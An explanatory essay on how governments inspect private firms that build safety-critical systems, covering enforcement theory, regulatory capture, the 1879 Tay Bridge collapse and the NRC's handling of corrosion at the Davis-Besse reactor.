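# Government inspection of private firms that build safety-critical systems

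## How governments inspect private firms

Private firms build and run many of the systems whose failure can kill large numbers of people, such as dams, reactors, airliners and medical implants. Governments inspect these firms by having officials, or people acting for them, examine a firm's works, records or staff. This practice is old in engineering and medicine, but governments have only in the past few years begun to inspect the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models.

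Governments inspect because the public bears much of the risk while the firm holds most of the information. A dam owner who puts off a repair keeps all the money saved, while the people living downstream bear most of the danger. The owner's engineers have the drawings, test results and maintenance log, but the residents cannot check the spillway themselves. Economists call this gap an information asymmetry. Regulators face it too, because the firm knows more about its system than they do. Courts can make a firm pay after a disaster, but by then people have died, and a bankrupt firm pays little.

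With AI, the firm as well as the inspector may not know how a system works. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, cites a joint statement by federal regulators that the workings of many automated systems are unclear to most people and, in some cases, to the developer. In those cases, the inspector has to require the firm to find out, because the firm can't hand over information it doesn't have.

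### The forms inspection takes

The most powerful form of inspection is approval, where nobody may use or sell a product until the government permits it. In the United States, a drug company may not market a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the trial results and approved it. Approval gives the regulator the most leverage because the firm earns nothing from the product until it is approved. But the regulator judges the product only as it is at the time of review, and afterwards machines wear, owners cut staff and engineers change designs.

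In the years that follow, inspectors visit periodically. A nursing-home inspector, for example, walks the wards, reads the care records and talks to residents. If a fault could become a disaster between visits, a government may post resident inspectors, who work permanently at one firm's site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this at nuclear power plants, and some writers on AI policy want similarly continuous supervision of AI companies.

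Regulators also rely on others for parts of an inspection. Under delegation, the firm's own employees make findings on the regulator's behalf, as engineers at Boeing do for the US Federal Aviation Administration. In a third-party audit, a private body does the checking, and the firm often chooses and pays the auditor, as a listed company does with the accountancy firm that audits its books. Both arrangements provide expertise that the state lacks, but both create a conflict of interest.

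A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The firm writes it, and the regulator looks for flaws in it. Operators of oil platforms in British waters must produce one. This requirement followed a fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea that killed 167 people in 1988. The British government asked a judge, Lord Cullen, to lead an inquiry into the causes, and he recommended safety cases.

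### Access, detection, decision, follow-up

Any inspection protects the public only if four steps succeed. The inspectors must reach the relevant works, records and people (access) and recognise the fault (detection). The regulator must then decide to act on it (decision) and make sure that the firm complies (follow-up).

Inspectors lack access when the law gives them no right to look, or when there are too few of them to use the right they have. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, describe British fisheries as a case of the second kind. Boats move, landing sites are spread along the whole coast, and the budget covered inspections of only a very small proportion of vessels and landings. The authorities therefore relied heavily on skippers to report their own catches, and under-reporting was extensive. As for legal rights, NTIA quotes the policy analyst Alex Engler,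 who wrote in 2023 that many American agencies had no authority to subpoena data, code and models, or to make firms retain them.

An inspector who gains entry may still miss the fault. Heyes (1994) adds that an inspector may find a breach but be unable to gather enough evidence to support a penalty. Firms can also hide violations. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* models a regulator that decides how often and how closely to inspect and whether to give warning. The firm then decides how much effort to put into concealment, and the regulator cannot observe that effort. In this model, concealment lowers the chance of detection, and additional concealment has more effect when monitoring is intense, so closer scrutiny gives the firm more reason to hide violations.

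At the decision step, a regulator that knows of a fault may order a repair, impose a fine, stop the work, or defer to the firm. Deferring means letting the firm carry on despite the fault, or accepting its account without proof. A regulator may defer without any corrupt motive. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes agencies whose only effective power is to suspend or withdraw a licence. Taking a television station off the air, for example, is so drastic that an agency can do it only in extraordinary cases. In practice, the agency therefore has no sanction for ordinary breaches, and firms can work this out.

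Follow-up fails when nobody returns to check or when the deadline keeps moving. According to work by Langbein and Kerwin that Ayres and Braithwaite discuss, a firm that expects to bargain over its obligations has good reason to wait, because delay postpones the expense and may win a concession.

*Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) divides a regulator's work into five tasks: detection, response development, enforcement, assessment and modification. The last two require the regulator to scrutinize its own performance, which is difficult. In the fisheries case, the regulator could not determine how many infringements went undetected, so it could hardly tell whether its inspections worked.

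### When compliance pays

Economists commonly treat a firm's choice to obey a rule as a gamble. In the version that Heyes (1998) sets out, a firm that cares only about its average profit complies if, and only if, the cost of complying is no greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. That single chance bundles together several things that can go wrong separately, so it helps to split it. A firm gains by complying when

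p × d × e × F > C

where p is the chance that an inspection takes place, d the chance that the inspection detects the breach, e the chance that the regulator then enforces, F the penalty and C the cost of compliance. The first three letters follow access, detection and decision. Follow-up enters through F, since a fine that the firm bargains down or never pays is a smaller fine.

For illustration, suppose the penalty is 50 million, compliance costs 10 million, and each of the three chances is 0.5. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 50 million, or 6.25 million. That is less than 10 million, so the firm does not comply. If the regulator instead acts on every breach it detects (e = 1), the expected penalty rises to 12.5 million and the firm complies, even though the regulator has hired no more inspectors and the fine is unchanged.

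Doubling the fine to 100 million would have had the same effect on paper, and it looks easier than hiring people or confronting industry, but F and e are not independent. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this to criminal law, where juries will not convict if they think a sentence is excessive, and police officers decline to arrest drunk drivers who face mandatory prison. If no official dares impose a fine, e is close to zero and the size of F hardly matters.

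The condition also leaves out harm to the public. The firm weighs C against its own penalty, so even a breach that could flood a town counts only through the fine the law sets for it. The condition also omits the firm's own losses from an accident and any damage to its reputation. It assumes that the firm knows it is in breach and can estimate all three chances, but an owner may sincerely believe that a cracked component is sound. A penalty cannot deter a fault that the firm has not noticed, though an inspection might find it.

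The evidence on how firms respond is mixed. *Certainty of Punishment* cites many studies of ordinary crime and of regulation in which a higher chance of punishment or a larger penalty reduced offences. Scholz (1997) reports that American workplaces became safer after the federal safety agency penalised them, but that the size of the penalty made little difference, which does not fit the formula well. Both findings could hold if a penalty works partly by making managers look at a hazard, since a small fine may do that as well as a large one.

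Many people and firms also obey rules when inspections are rare, which is more compliance than the formula predicts (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006). One explanation, due to Harrington, is that a regulator can move offenders it catches into a group with a different chance of inspection and a different fine, so they have to consider their future treatment as well as the immediate penalty. Cason and Gangadharan tested this explanation in a laboratory, and participants' compliance changed less sharply than the model predicted. The formula is therefore a poor predictor of what a given firm will do. It is more useful for finding the weak factor in an inspection regime, because it shows that a high fine cannot make up for a regulator that never inspects or never acts.

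### The enforcement ladder

A regulator may not know in advance whether a firm obeys out of conviction or only out of fear, so it needs an approach that works for both. Ayres and Braithwaite propose a series of increasingly severe responses, which they call a pyramid because most cases should end at the lowest and widest level. In their example, the regulator begins with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then shuts the plant or suspends its licence, and finally revokes the licence. When a firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down the pyramid.

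Game theory provides part of the logic for how regulators treat firms. John Scholz, in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984), modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by exploiting the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both exploit than if both cooperate. The firm exploits the regulator by evading the law, and the regulator exploits the firm by punishing it when it is trying to comply. When the two interact repeatedly, a good strategy for the regulator is to cooperate first, retaliate as soon as the firm cheats, and forgive as soon as it stops.

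Braithwaite reached the same prescription through years of interviews and observation in drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes. He found managers who did costly things because the law required them to, even where nobody would have prosecuted them for failing to. Treating such people as crooks insults them and reduces their goodwill. Punishment is also expensive, and a mining inspectorate that prefers it spends more time in court than in mines. But some firms will take advantage of an inspectorate that relies on persuasion alone. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate from the US Office of Price Administration in the Second World War that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The remaining 75 per cent would probably obey, but only if the threat to punish the dishonest 5 per cent was credible.

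Their most important argument for inspection is that people tell friendly inspectors what they need to know, but tell little to inspectors who arrive looking like police. Braithwaite watched coal-mine safety directors take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and point to the files that documented the refusal. Inspections of American and Australian nursing homes rarely passed without a useful tip from a member of staff. In the formula, friendliness raises d, and a reputation for punishing everything may lower d even as it raises e. The threat of punishment is still necessary, because informants are partly motivated by the wish to avoid punishment themselves. This evidence comes from fieldwork without a controlled comparison, but it fits a finding Scholz reports, that cooperative enforcement reduced workplace injuries more than deterrence-oriented enforcement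 did.

Baldwin and Black accept that the ladder was an advance but raise several objections. Competition or industry habits may influence a firm's behaviour far more than the regulator does, in which case gradual escalation wastes resources. Returning to milder measures is difficult once a prosecution has damaged relations. And where the risk is catastrophic, a regulator may have to start near the top of the ladder. The last objection applies especially to dams and reactors, because the strategy depends on having another chance to respond to bad conduct, and the first serious breach may kill people.

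### Regulatory capture

Friendly relations between inspectors and firms can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates over those of the public. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that their strategy encourages it. Grabosky and Braithwaite studied 96 Australian agencies and found that agencies tended to be cooperative when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors dealt regularly with the same companies, and when many inspectors had come from that industry. Trust grows under these conditions, but inspectors also start to see matters as the firm does.

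People allege regulatory capture far more often than they prove it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers blame capture for almost any regulatory failure, and they set a stricter test. Someone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively to cause that shift. Showing that firms had a motive or benefited is not enough. By this standard, deference alone does not prove capture, since a regulator may let a firm carry on because it is short of staff, afraid of losing in court, or wrong about the engineering.

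Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Capture is weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than with none, and strong when the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it entirely. Earlier scholars worried mainly about established firms using regulation to keep out competitors. The kind that affects safety is what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced.

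Governments have tried to prevent capture by rotating inspectors and narrowing their discretion. But rotation loses the familiarity with a firm that brought inspectors tips, and an inspector bound to a rulebook has little to offer a firm that cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite propose instead to give a public-interest group access to everything the regulator sees, a seat at the negotiations and the same right to sue or prosecute. They admit that such groups can be captured too, and rely on competition for the seat to keep the group that holds it honest. This arrangement is easier to picture for nursing homes, where residents have families who visit, than for reactors or flight software, where few outsiders could follow the discussion.

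## Approval of the finished Tay Bridge

Private companies built Britain's railways in the nineteenth century, and the government began inspecting them only after many lines were running. An Act of 1840 let the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for commerce, appoint railway inspectors, and required companies to notify the Board before opening a new line. The Board chose army engineers, who became known as the Railway Inspectorate. An Act of 1842 also let the Board postpone an opening by up to a month at a time if an inspector reported that incomplete works or inadequate staffing would endanger passengers.

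The inspector could object to a finished line, but he could not reject the drawings before work started, and the law did not require him to visit the foundry or the building site. Once a line was open, the company did not have to follow his advice on how to run it. Shiels (2022), in *A Conflict of Interest at the Tay Bridge Disaster Inquiry*, suggests that the Board had not settled whether it was an adviser or a regulator. Inspection was also a small operation. In 1880 a member of Parliament put the cost of the inspectors at about £7,000 a year, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

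In 1870 Parliament authorised the North British Railway to build a bridge two miles long across the Firth of Tay at Dundee, for £350,000. The company's engineer, Thomas Bouch, had a reputation for building cheaply. He planned brick piers on rock, but the rock lay far deeper than the test borings had indicated, so he changed to fewer piers, longer spans and lighter ironwork. Thirteen spans in the middle, called the high girders, left 88 feet of clearance for ships. Each pier beneath them had six cast-iron columns, joined by horizontal struts and diagonal tie bars. The columns carried the weight of the trains, and the tie bars kept the pier from folding sideways in a crosswind.

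### Hutchinson's inspection

Major-General Charles Hutchinson, one of the Board's inspectors, examined the bridge from 25 to 27 February 1878, in good weather. The contractor had already finished and painted it. According to the official report, from which Banerjee reprints extracts, Hutchinson's main test was to have six coupled locomotives, each weighing 73 tons, driven across at 40 miles an hour. The girders bent moderately, the bridge trembled a little, and the bracing showed no looseness.

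This was a severe test of the bridge's ability to carry vertical load, but it did not test resistance to the sideways force of a gale. The six engines weighed more than three times as much as an ordinary passenger train, and the later inquiry agreed that the piers were strong enough to carry the vertical load. The Spectator, a London weekly, remarked days after the collapse that the weight of the trains was the only thing anyone could adequately test in practice.

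On 5 March Hutchinson reported that he saw no reason for the Board to object to passenger traffic. He suggested a limit of 25 miles an hour and asked for careful checks that the river was not washing away the bed around the foundations. He wrote that he would like, if possible, to return for the purpose of "observing the effects of a high wind" while a train was crossing. He did not make his approval depend on doing so, and the bridge opened on 1 June. George Anderson, the member for Glasgow, later complained in the Commons that Hutchinson had seen the danger and treated it as a scientific curiosity.

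Hutchinson inspected the bridge after it was finished, when much of what he needed to know was hidden. The foundry at Wormit, on the south shore, had cast columns with air holes and with walls thicker on one side than the other. Workmen filled some of the holes with a paste of beeswax, rosin, iron filings and lampblack, which looked like metal when rubbed with a stone. The foreman had hidden the paste even from his own manager, and it had been painted over by the time Hutchinson came. Workmen had also tightened the tie bars before he arrived, so he saw the bracing in its best condition.

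More time on site might not have helped. Bouch's own ironwork inspector, Macbeath, spent two months on the piers before Hutchinson's visit, according to The Open University's *5.11 Further evidence on stability*. Macbeath too looked at painted iron, and he admitted to the inquiry that he would not have recognised the signs of a repaired casting anyway.

Inspecting the bridge also could not show what wind pressure Bouch had assumed in his design. Hutchinson could have asked him, but the Board had no rule for judging his answer. The one warning had come during construction in 1877, when a gale blew two of the high girders off their temporary supports and into the river. The Open University's *3.4 Building the bridge* records that a worker died.

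### The collapse and the evidence

On the evening of 28 December 1879 a violent gale blew almost directly across the bridge. The high girders fell with a passenger train inside them, and everyone aboard died. The inquiry estimated from the tickets that 74 or 75 people were on the train, though researchers have since identified only 59 victims.

Within three days of the collapse, the Board of Trade appointed a Court of Inquiry. Its chairman was Henry Rothery, a lawyer who investigated shipwrecks. The other two members were engineers: William Yolland, the Board's own Chief Inspector of Railways, and William Barlow, president of the Institution of Civil Engineers. The court heard 120 witnesses and asked 19,919 questions, according to Brooklyn College's *The Tay Bridge Disaster*.

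The most damaging evidence concerned small parts of the piers. A bolt fastened each tie bar to a lug, a projection cast as part of the column. Because the foundry had cast the bolt holes instead of drilling them, the holes were slightly conical, and each bolt pressed on a narrow edge. Under load, that edge crushed the bolt's thread and the tie went slack. In tests, the lugs bore only about a third of the load their size implied. Henry Law, the engineer the court hired to examine the wreckage, also found a weakness in the wedges that held the ties tight. In his report, which the Board of Trade published, he wrote that their bearing surface was about a fifth of what the strength of the bar required.

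The ties began to slacken within five months of the opening. The railway had left maintenance of the bridge to Bouch, and Bouch had given the job to Henry Noble, a bricklayer with no experience of ironwork. In October 1878 Noble heard tie bars rattling. He drove pieces of iron packing into the loose joints, about 150 of them by Law's estimate, which stopped the noise but may have fixed the piers in a distorted shape. He told Bouch about cracks he had found in some columns, but not about the loose ties. Yolland and Barlow thought that if he had reported them, there would have been ample time to fit stronger ties.

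The railway also failed to enforce the speed limit that the Board of Trade had recommended, and it was a passenger who checked whether trains kept to it. William Robertson, an engineer and former provost of Dundee, timed northbound trains from his seat with a pocket watch and twice found them crossing the high girders at over 40 miles an hour. He complained to the stationmaster three times. When nothing changed, he took the ferry north and used the train only to come back. Inspection of the bridge had failed at two of the four necessary steps, detection in 1878 and follow-up afterwards.

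The court found that the profession had no agreed figure for wind pressure. Bouch testified that he had made no special allowance for wind. He relied on advice that the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, had given in 1873 about Bouch's proposed suspension bridge over the Firth of Forth. Airy had said that 10 pounds per square foot was a reasonable average over a span of 1,600 feet, though gusts might reach 40 pounds in places. He later told the court that 40 pounds could act on a whole span of the Tay Bridge. Other engineers gave working figures of 20, 28 and 30 pounds.

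In a letter of October 1869, printed in *Court of Inquiry Findings*, Bouch had also asked Yolland at the Board of Trade whether he needed to consider wind on open lattice girders with spans of up to 200 feet. Yolland replied that for such girders "we do not take the force of the wind into account". This advice did not cover the 245-foot length to which Bouch later extended most of the high spans, or the piers, which were the part that failed. Still, it shows that the Board was indifferent to wind well before Hutchinson's inspection.

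### Two reports and the question of blame

The three members agreed on most of the engineering. They found that the foundations and girders were sound, that the cross-bracing and its fastenings were too weak for the gale, and that supervision had been poor both at the foundry and on the finished bridge. Yolland and Barlow's report was twelve pages long and named nobody as responsible. In a separate 56-page report, Rothery called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained" and mainly blamed Bouch for all three faults. He also criticised the contractors for leaving the foundry to a foreman, and the railway for ignoring the speed limit.

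They disagreed partly about what the court had been instructed to do. By law, it had to establish the causes and circumstances of the accident. Rothery thought this included saying who was at fault. By his account, his colleagues privately agreed about Bouch but thought it was not their place to say so. The Spectator's *The Tay Bridge Reports* sided with Rothery. It argued that if an inquiry reports only that a certain kind of iron breaks, contractors will go on using it because the profit is certain and the accident remote, whereas a contractor who expects to be named will think harder before using it.

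A week later, *The Tay Bridge Report*, a letter in the same magazine, The Spectator, pointed out that Yolland and Barlow had publicly denied agreeing with Rothery about Bouch. Its writer asked why readers should prefer the engineering conclusions of the court's only non-engineer. The letter weakens Rothery's claim to speak for the whole court, but it does not answer the magazine's argument about deterrence. That argument applies only to faults that somebody knew about, so it fits the foreman who used paste better than Bouch, who said he had never known that the bolt holes were conical.

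### The Board of Trade's own part

Rothery did not pass judgment on Hutchinson. He wrote that nobody could in future justify ignoring wind pressure on such a structure, as the Board seemed to have done, but that any fault of Hutchinson's did not relieve Bouch of responsibility. In July 1880 Sir Alexander Gordon told the Commons that the Board and its officers were as much on trial as the railway. He said that the inspectors existed to guarantee the safety of lines before they opened, and that one of them had passed this bridge. He asked that Hutchinson's report also go to a parliamentary committee that was about to consider rebuilding the bridge. Joseph Chamberlain, the minister in charge of the Board, refused, saying that the committee was there to settle engineering and commercial questions, not to decide who was to blame.

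No outside body therefore examined the Board's conduct. The Board asked Hutchinson to comment on the findings, and Chamberlain signed a statement supporting him. According to Shiels, the Board cited its small staff and limited powers in its defence, and said that its inspection did not guarantee the design. It held Bouch responsible for the defects and invited the Scottish authorities to prosecute him. They declined because the Lord Advocate, Scotland's chief prosecutor, thought that Bouch had acted in good faith on the defective science of the time.

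Shiels argues that the inquiry was unfair because Yolland was judging a question on which he had advised the designer. The same objection applies to Barlow, one of the engineers who had endorsed Airy's figures in 1873. Their technical findings may still have been right, since Rothery, who had no such conflict, reached nearly the same ones. The conflict matters more for what the court did not examine, including how the Board had come to approve large bridges without asking about wind.

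### Whether approval moves responsibility to the state

Some people opposed stricter approval because they thought it would make the government responsible for private works. When the Commons proposed that its committee consider how to build a new bridge that would be permanently safe, Captain Aylmer objected that this would make the House responsible for the bridge. The argument behind the objection is that an engineer who is solely responsible for a structure has a strong reason to check it. If officials approve his design in detail, he may rely on their check, and if the bridge falls he can say that he built what they approved.

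The Tay Bridge gives this argument some support, because its engineer, Bouch, relied on even a single informal letter from an official. He told Yolland in 1869 that he was asking about wind only so that he could "act in accordance with the views of the Board of Trade", and at the inquiry he cited Yolland's reply in his defence.

But the argument also assumes that sole responsibility makes an engineer careful, and it did not make Bouch careful. The state had taken over none of his supervision. He had spent over £9,000 on inspection but could not produce a witness who had checked the castings for him. Approval did not protect him after the disaster either, and he died within a year with his reputation ruined. Although one disaster cannot show how engineers would behave under stricter approval, this one shows that light approval can mislead the public. The department that had officially certified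 the bridge as safe for passengers later denied having guaranteed its design.

Engineers also disagreed about which kind of stricter check would have saved the bridge. Law concluded that it would not have failed as it did if the contractor had built it perfectly to the design. On that view, an official reading the drawings might well have passed them, and only someone at the foundry could have found the fault. The structural engineer Tom Martin, whom Banerjee quotes, holds that the design doomed the bridge and that a later, stronger wind would have brought it down. If he is right, a rule on wind would have exposed the danger before anyone cast a column.

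### The wind rule and the Forth Bridge

The Open University's *5.13 Conclusion of the BoT enquiry* quotes Yolland and Barlow as reporting that neither the Board of Trade nor the engineering profession had a rule on wind pressure for railway structures. They recommended that the Board establish one. Rothery disagreed and, though he was the harshest on Bouch, wanted engineers to settle the figure themselves.

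The Board appointed a commission of five, including Yolland and Barlow. The commissioners compared wind speeds and pressures recorded at an observatory near Liverpool and found that, in high winds, the greatest pressure roughly followed

P = V² / 100

where P is the pressure in pounds per square foot and V the average wind speed over an hour in miles per hour. On the night of the collapse, instruments at Glasgow recorded an hourly average of 71 miles an hour, which gives about 50 pounds. The commission recommended designing for 56 pounds with a safety factor of four, meaning that the structure should fail only under four times that load. Later measurements suggested that the observatory's pressures were too high, so the rule probably erred on the side of caution. An inspector now had a number to ask for.

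Inspectors also became stricter about finished work. In 1880 they examined another of Bouch's iron viaducts, over the South Esk at Montrose, and found that it did not match its design and many piers were out of plumb. It distorted badly during 36 hours of tests with standing and moving loads. Yolland condemned it, and the company had to rebuild it before opening the line. An inspector could evidently find serious faults in a completed structure if he compared it with the drawings and loaded it for long enough, but by then the company had paid for the whole viaduct.

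At the Firth of Forth, the railway companies abandoned Bouch's suspension bridge for a steel design by John Fowler and Benjamin Baker, which contractors built between 1883 and 1890. Government inspectors, including Hutchinson, visited regularly during construction. They could examine foundations before masonry covered them and steel before it was painted, so the builders could correct faults while repairs were still cheap. These visits made Aylmer's objection harder to dismiss, because a department that has watched a bridge go up can less easily say that it inspected only the result. The visits did not solve the problem of follow-up, as drivers often ignored the finished bridge's speed limit of 40 miles an hour.

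## The reactor at Davis-Besse that was allowed to keep running

Britain's railway inspectors visited the Forth Bridge while contractors were building it, but had little power over the railway once trains were running. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has much stronger powers over nuclear power plants. It stations inspectors at every operating plant and can order a plant's owner to shut it down. In 2001, NRC engineers suspected a leak in the reactor at Davis-Besse, a plant on Lake Erie in Ohio, and drafted an order to close it for inspection, but the NRC withheld the order and let the plant run into February 2002. After the plant shut down, workers found that acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor.

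### How the NRC watches a plant

Specialists from the NRC's regional offices and headquarters join the resident inspectors for particular inspections. The inspectors can't look at everything. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report for Congress on Davis-Besse, a plant's staff typically write several thousand reports a year on conditions that need attention. The NRC therefore concentrates on the equipment and activities it considers most important to safety.

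Since April 2000 the NRC has judged plants under the Reactor Oversight Process. It combines inspectors' findings with performance indicators, which are figures the owner reports, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns and the rate at which cooling water leaks. The NRC grades the results green, white, yellow or red. Green means that a problem has very little effect on safety. The owner still has to correct it, but the NRC need not take formal action.

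For more serious problems, the NRC can issue an order that changes, suspends or revokes the plant's licence. It can also impose fines, which in 2004 could reach $120,000 per violation per day. In its first 28 years the NRC ordered only one operating plant to shut down. This was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and the order followed the NRC's discovery in 1987 that control-room staff were sleeping on duty. Ayres and Braithwaite's warning about sanctions too drastic for ordinary use seems to apply to shutdown orders.

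### The bulletin and the draft order

Davis-Besse is a pressurised water reactor. Water under high pressure cools the nuclear fuel inside a steel vessel, and operators dissolve boric acid in the water to help control the reaction. The lid of the vessel, called the head, is carbon steel more than six inches thick. Tubes called nozzles pass through it and hold the machinery that moves the control rods. Boric acid can corrode carbon steel, so a thin layer of stainless steel lines the inside of the head, but not the outside.

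Between November 2000 and April 2001, operators found cracked nozzles at four reactors. At two of them, the cracks ran lengthwise. The NRC expected that such cracks would leak and operators would repair them long before anything broke. At the other two, both at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, some cracks ran around the nozzle. If a crack went all the way around, the pressure could blow the nozzle out of the head, and cooling water would escape through the hole in what engineers call a loss-of-coolant accident. If the emergency cooling also failed, the fuel could melt.

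On 3 August 2001 the NRC sent a bulletin to the owners of all 69 reactors of this type. It recommended that owners of the 12 reactors most at risk inspect the nozzles by 31 December, which required a shutdown. An owner who wanted to wait had to explain why that was safe. The NRC's Inspector General (2002), in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*, found that the staff had chosen the date to give owners five months to schedule a shutdown and find the scarce crews and equipment, and had not based it on a calculation of crack growth.

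By the start of November, the owners of ten of the 12 reactors had inspected them or agreed to do so. The NRC gave an eleventh, D.C. Cook Unit 2, an extra 19 days because it had already been idle for part of the year. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, accepted that its reactor was highly susceptible but wanted to wait until its planned refuelling shutdown on 30 March 2002. It argued largely from the condition of the nozzles at its refuelling shutdowns in 1996, 1998 and 2000, and sent photographs. The NRC's staff thought the photographs were too poor to justify an exception.

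The staff also had evidence from similar plants. Inspections had found cracks at all six of the other operating reactors built by the same manufacturer. On 16 November the director of the NRC's reactor office sent his superior a draft shutdown order, with a memo saying it was "unacceptable" for a plant to run past 31 December without the inspection. The NRC's lawyers had no legal objection. On 19 November the NRC told FirstEnergy that Davis-Besse probably had cracks too. The draft order reached the commissioners on 21 November, and the staff planned to issue it after at least five business days.

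### The compromise

Around 27 November a senior manager in the reactor office told FirstEnergy's president about the order and asked what the company could do to persuade the NRC not to issue it. FirstEnergy sent a list the same afternoon. It offered to shut down by 16 February, to run the reactor at 598°F instead of 605°F to slow the cracking, and to postpone maintenance that would take safety systems out of service. It also promised additional training and a dedicated operator to respond to an accident. It said it could not refuel before 16 February because it could not get the new fuel any sooner.

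The next day, after a public meeting with the company, 12 to 16 NRC staff met for several hours and voted twice. In the first vote, on whether to accept the offer or issue the order, three people favoured the order. In the second, everyone agreed that a nozzle was unlikely to blow out before 16 February and that no significant safety concern ruled out running the reactor until then. The director asked the three dissenters whether they were comfortable with the result. They said they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and he dropped the order. The NRC could not give the Inspector General a record of the discussion or a list of who attended.

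The staff answered a different question in each vote. The NRC may act when it lacks reasonable assurance that a plant can operate safely, and the draft order stated that this assurance was missing. The second vote was about whether an accident was likely within a few weeks. An engineer could think an accident unlikely and still believe that nobody knew enough about the nozzles to run the plant.

### What was left holding the pressure

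Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002. The inspection found five cracked nozzles according to the Inspector General, or three according to GAO, and the damage to them was no worse than the NRC had predicted. In early March, workers repairing the nozzles found a cavity in the reactor vessel head beside one of them. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary that draws on the NRC's review, describes this as a chance discovery.

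Water had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the boric acid in it had dissolved the surrounding steel, leaving a cavity about five inches long, four to five inches wide and six inches deep. Only the stainless steel lining remained at the bottom. The Inspector General gives its thickness as about three-eighths of an inch, and GAO as three-sixteenths.

The lining was designed to keep acid away from the carbon steel, not to hold pressure. Over the cavity, it was now all that kept the pressurised water in the reactor, and it had bulged slightly and begun to crack. In May 2004 the NRC estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months from 16 February. FirstEnergy had originally asked to run until 30 March, which on the shortest estimate would have left little more than two weeks' margin.

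### What the resident inspectors had seen

The NRC's investigators concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years. GAO later found that the NRC's resident inspectors had seen several signs of it in that time.

Before mid-1998, Davis-Besse lost about 0.06 gallons of water a minute through leaks that nobody could trace. The rate then rose to as much as 0.8. FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve in 1999, but the rate settled at 0.15 to 0.25, still well above its old level. Because the NRC allowed up to 1 gallon a minute, its inspectors did not pursue the cause. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of that limit.

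Boric acid was also collecting around the reactor building. Workers had seldom needed to clean the building's air coolers before 1998, but they cleaned them 28 times between late that year and May 2001. Filters on the radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, clogged repeatedly and contained rust. NRC inspectors recorded this in 1999 but concluded it was a "distraction to plant personnel".

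A FirstEnergy official said that during the refuelling shutdown in 2000 he showed one of the two resident inspectors a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the reactor head. The inspector did not remember the photographs, but told GAO that they would not have worried him because he would have expected FirstEnergy to clean the head before restarting. FirstEnergy's records indicated that it had cleaned the head, but it had left some of the acid in place. In Ideastream's *Davis-Besse Documentary* (2002), an NRC official describes deposits so hard that the plant's staff used crowbars to break them off.

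The inspectors failed to act mainly because they did not know what the rust and acid meant. NRC headquarters had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could damage reactors, and in 1988 it had asked owners to set up programmes to control it. Yet the regional inspector who oversaw the work on the head in 2000 told GAO that he was unaware of the NRC's letters and bulletins on the subject. The resident inspectors did not pass everything they saw to specialists who might have recognised the danger.

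The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. The NRC's regional office was busy with plants that had worse reputations. It had no senior project engineer for Davis-Besse for about a year from mid-1997, and again from September 1999 to May 2000. Under the new oversight process, inspectors could report only issues of more than minor significance. A leak below the limit did not qualify, and the plant's grades stayed green until workers found the cavity.

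GAO acknowledged that more staff might not have changed the outcome. The NRC had access to the evidence, and its inspectors had seen much of it, but they failed to detect the problem.

### Cost, proof and the risk estimate

The Inspector General concluded that the NRC had made its decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. At the time, one of the NRC's performance goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on plant owners, and its staff told him that they had considered cost. One manager had written in an email that it would "clearly be punitive" to make a plant sit idle for a month waiting for inspection equipment.

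He also found that the staff had demanded absolute proof of a leak before ordering a shutdown, although the regulations did not require it. GAO called this a Catch-22, since the NRC could not prove the leak without inspecting the nozzles and could not inspect them while the plant was running. The director told the Inspector General that he had lacked a regulatory basis for the order, but nobody else interviewed shared this concern. The director also had little reason to fear a court case, because FirstEnergy's president had told him that the plant would close voluntarily before the end of the year if the NRC's technical staff remained unconvinced that it was safe.

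The choice of deadline also weakened the staff's position. The commissioners' assistants asked why running the plant on 5 January would be worse than running it on 31 December, and the staff had no good answer. But almost any deadline would face the same objection, because the danger from a growing crack increases gradually.

GAO reported that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant. The staff instead used its guidance on licence changes, which contained five safety principles but no explanation of how to weigh them or what to do if a plant failed some of them. In the briefing on their decision, the staff acknowledged that letting Davis-Besse keep running did not explicitly meet four of the five.

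One principle was that a change should add little to the risk of damage to the reactor core. To estimate the added risk, the NRC multiplied the chance that a nozzle would fail and cause a loss-of-coolant accident in a given year by the chance that such an accident would damage the core:

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year

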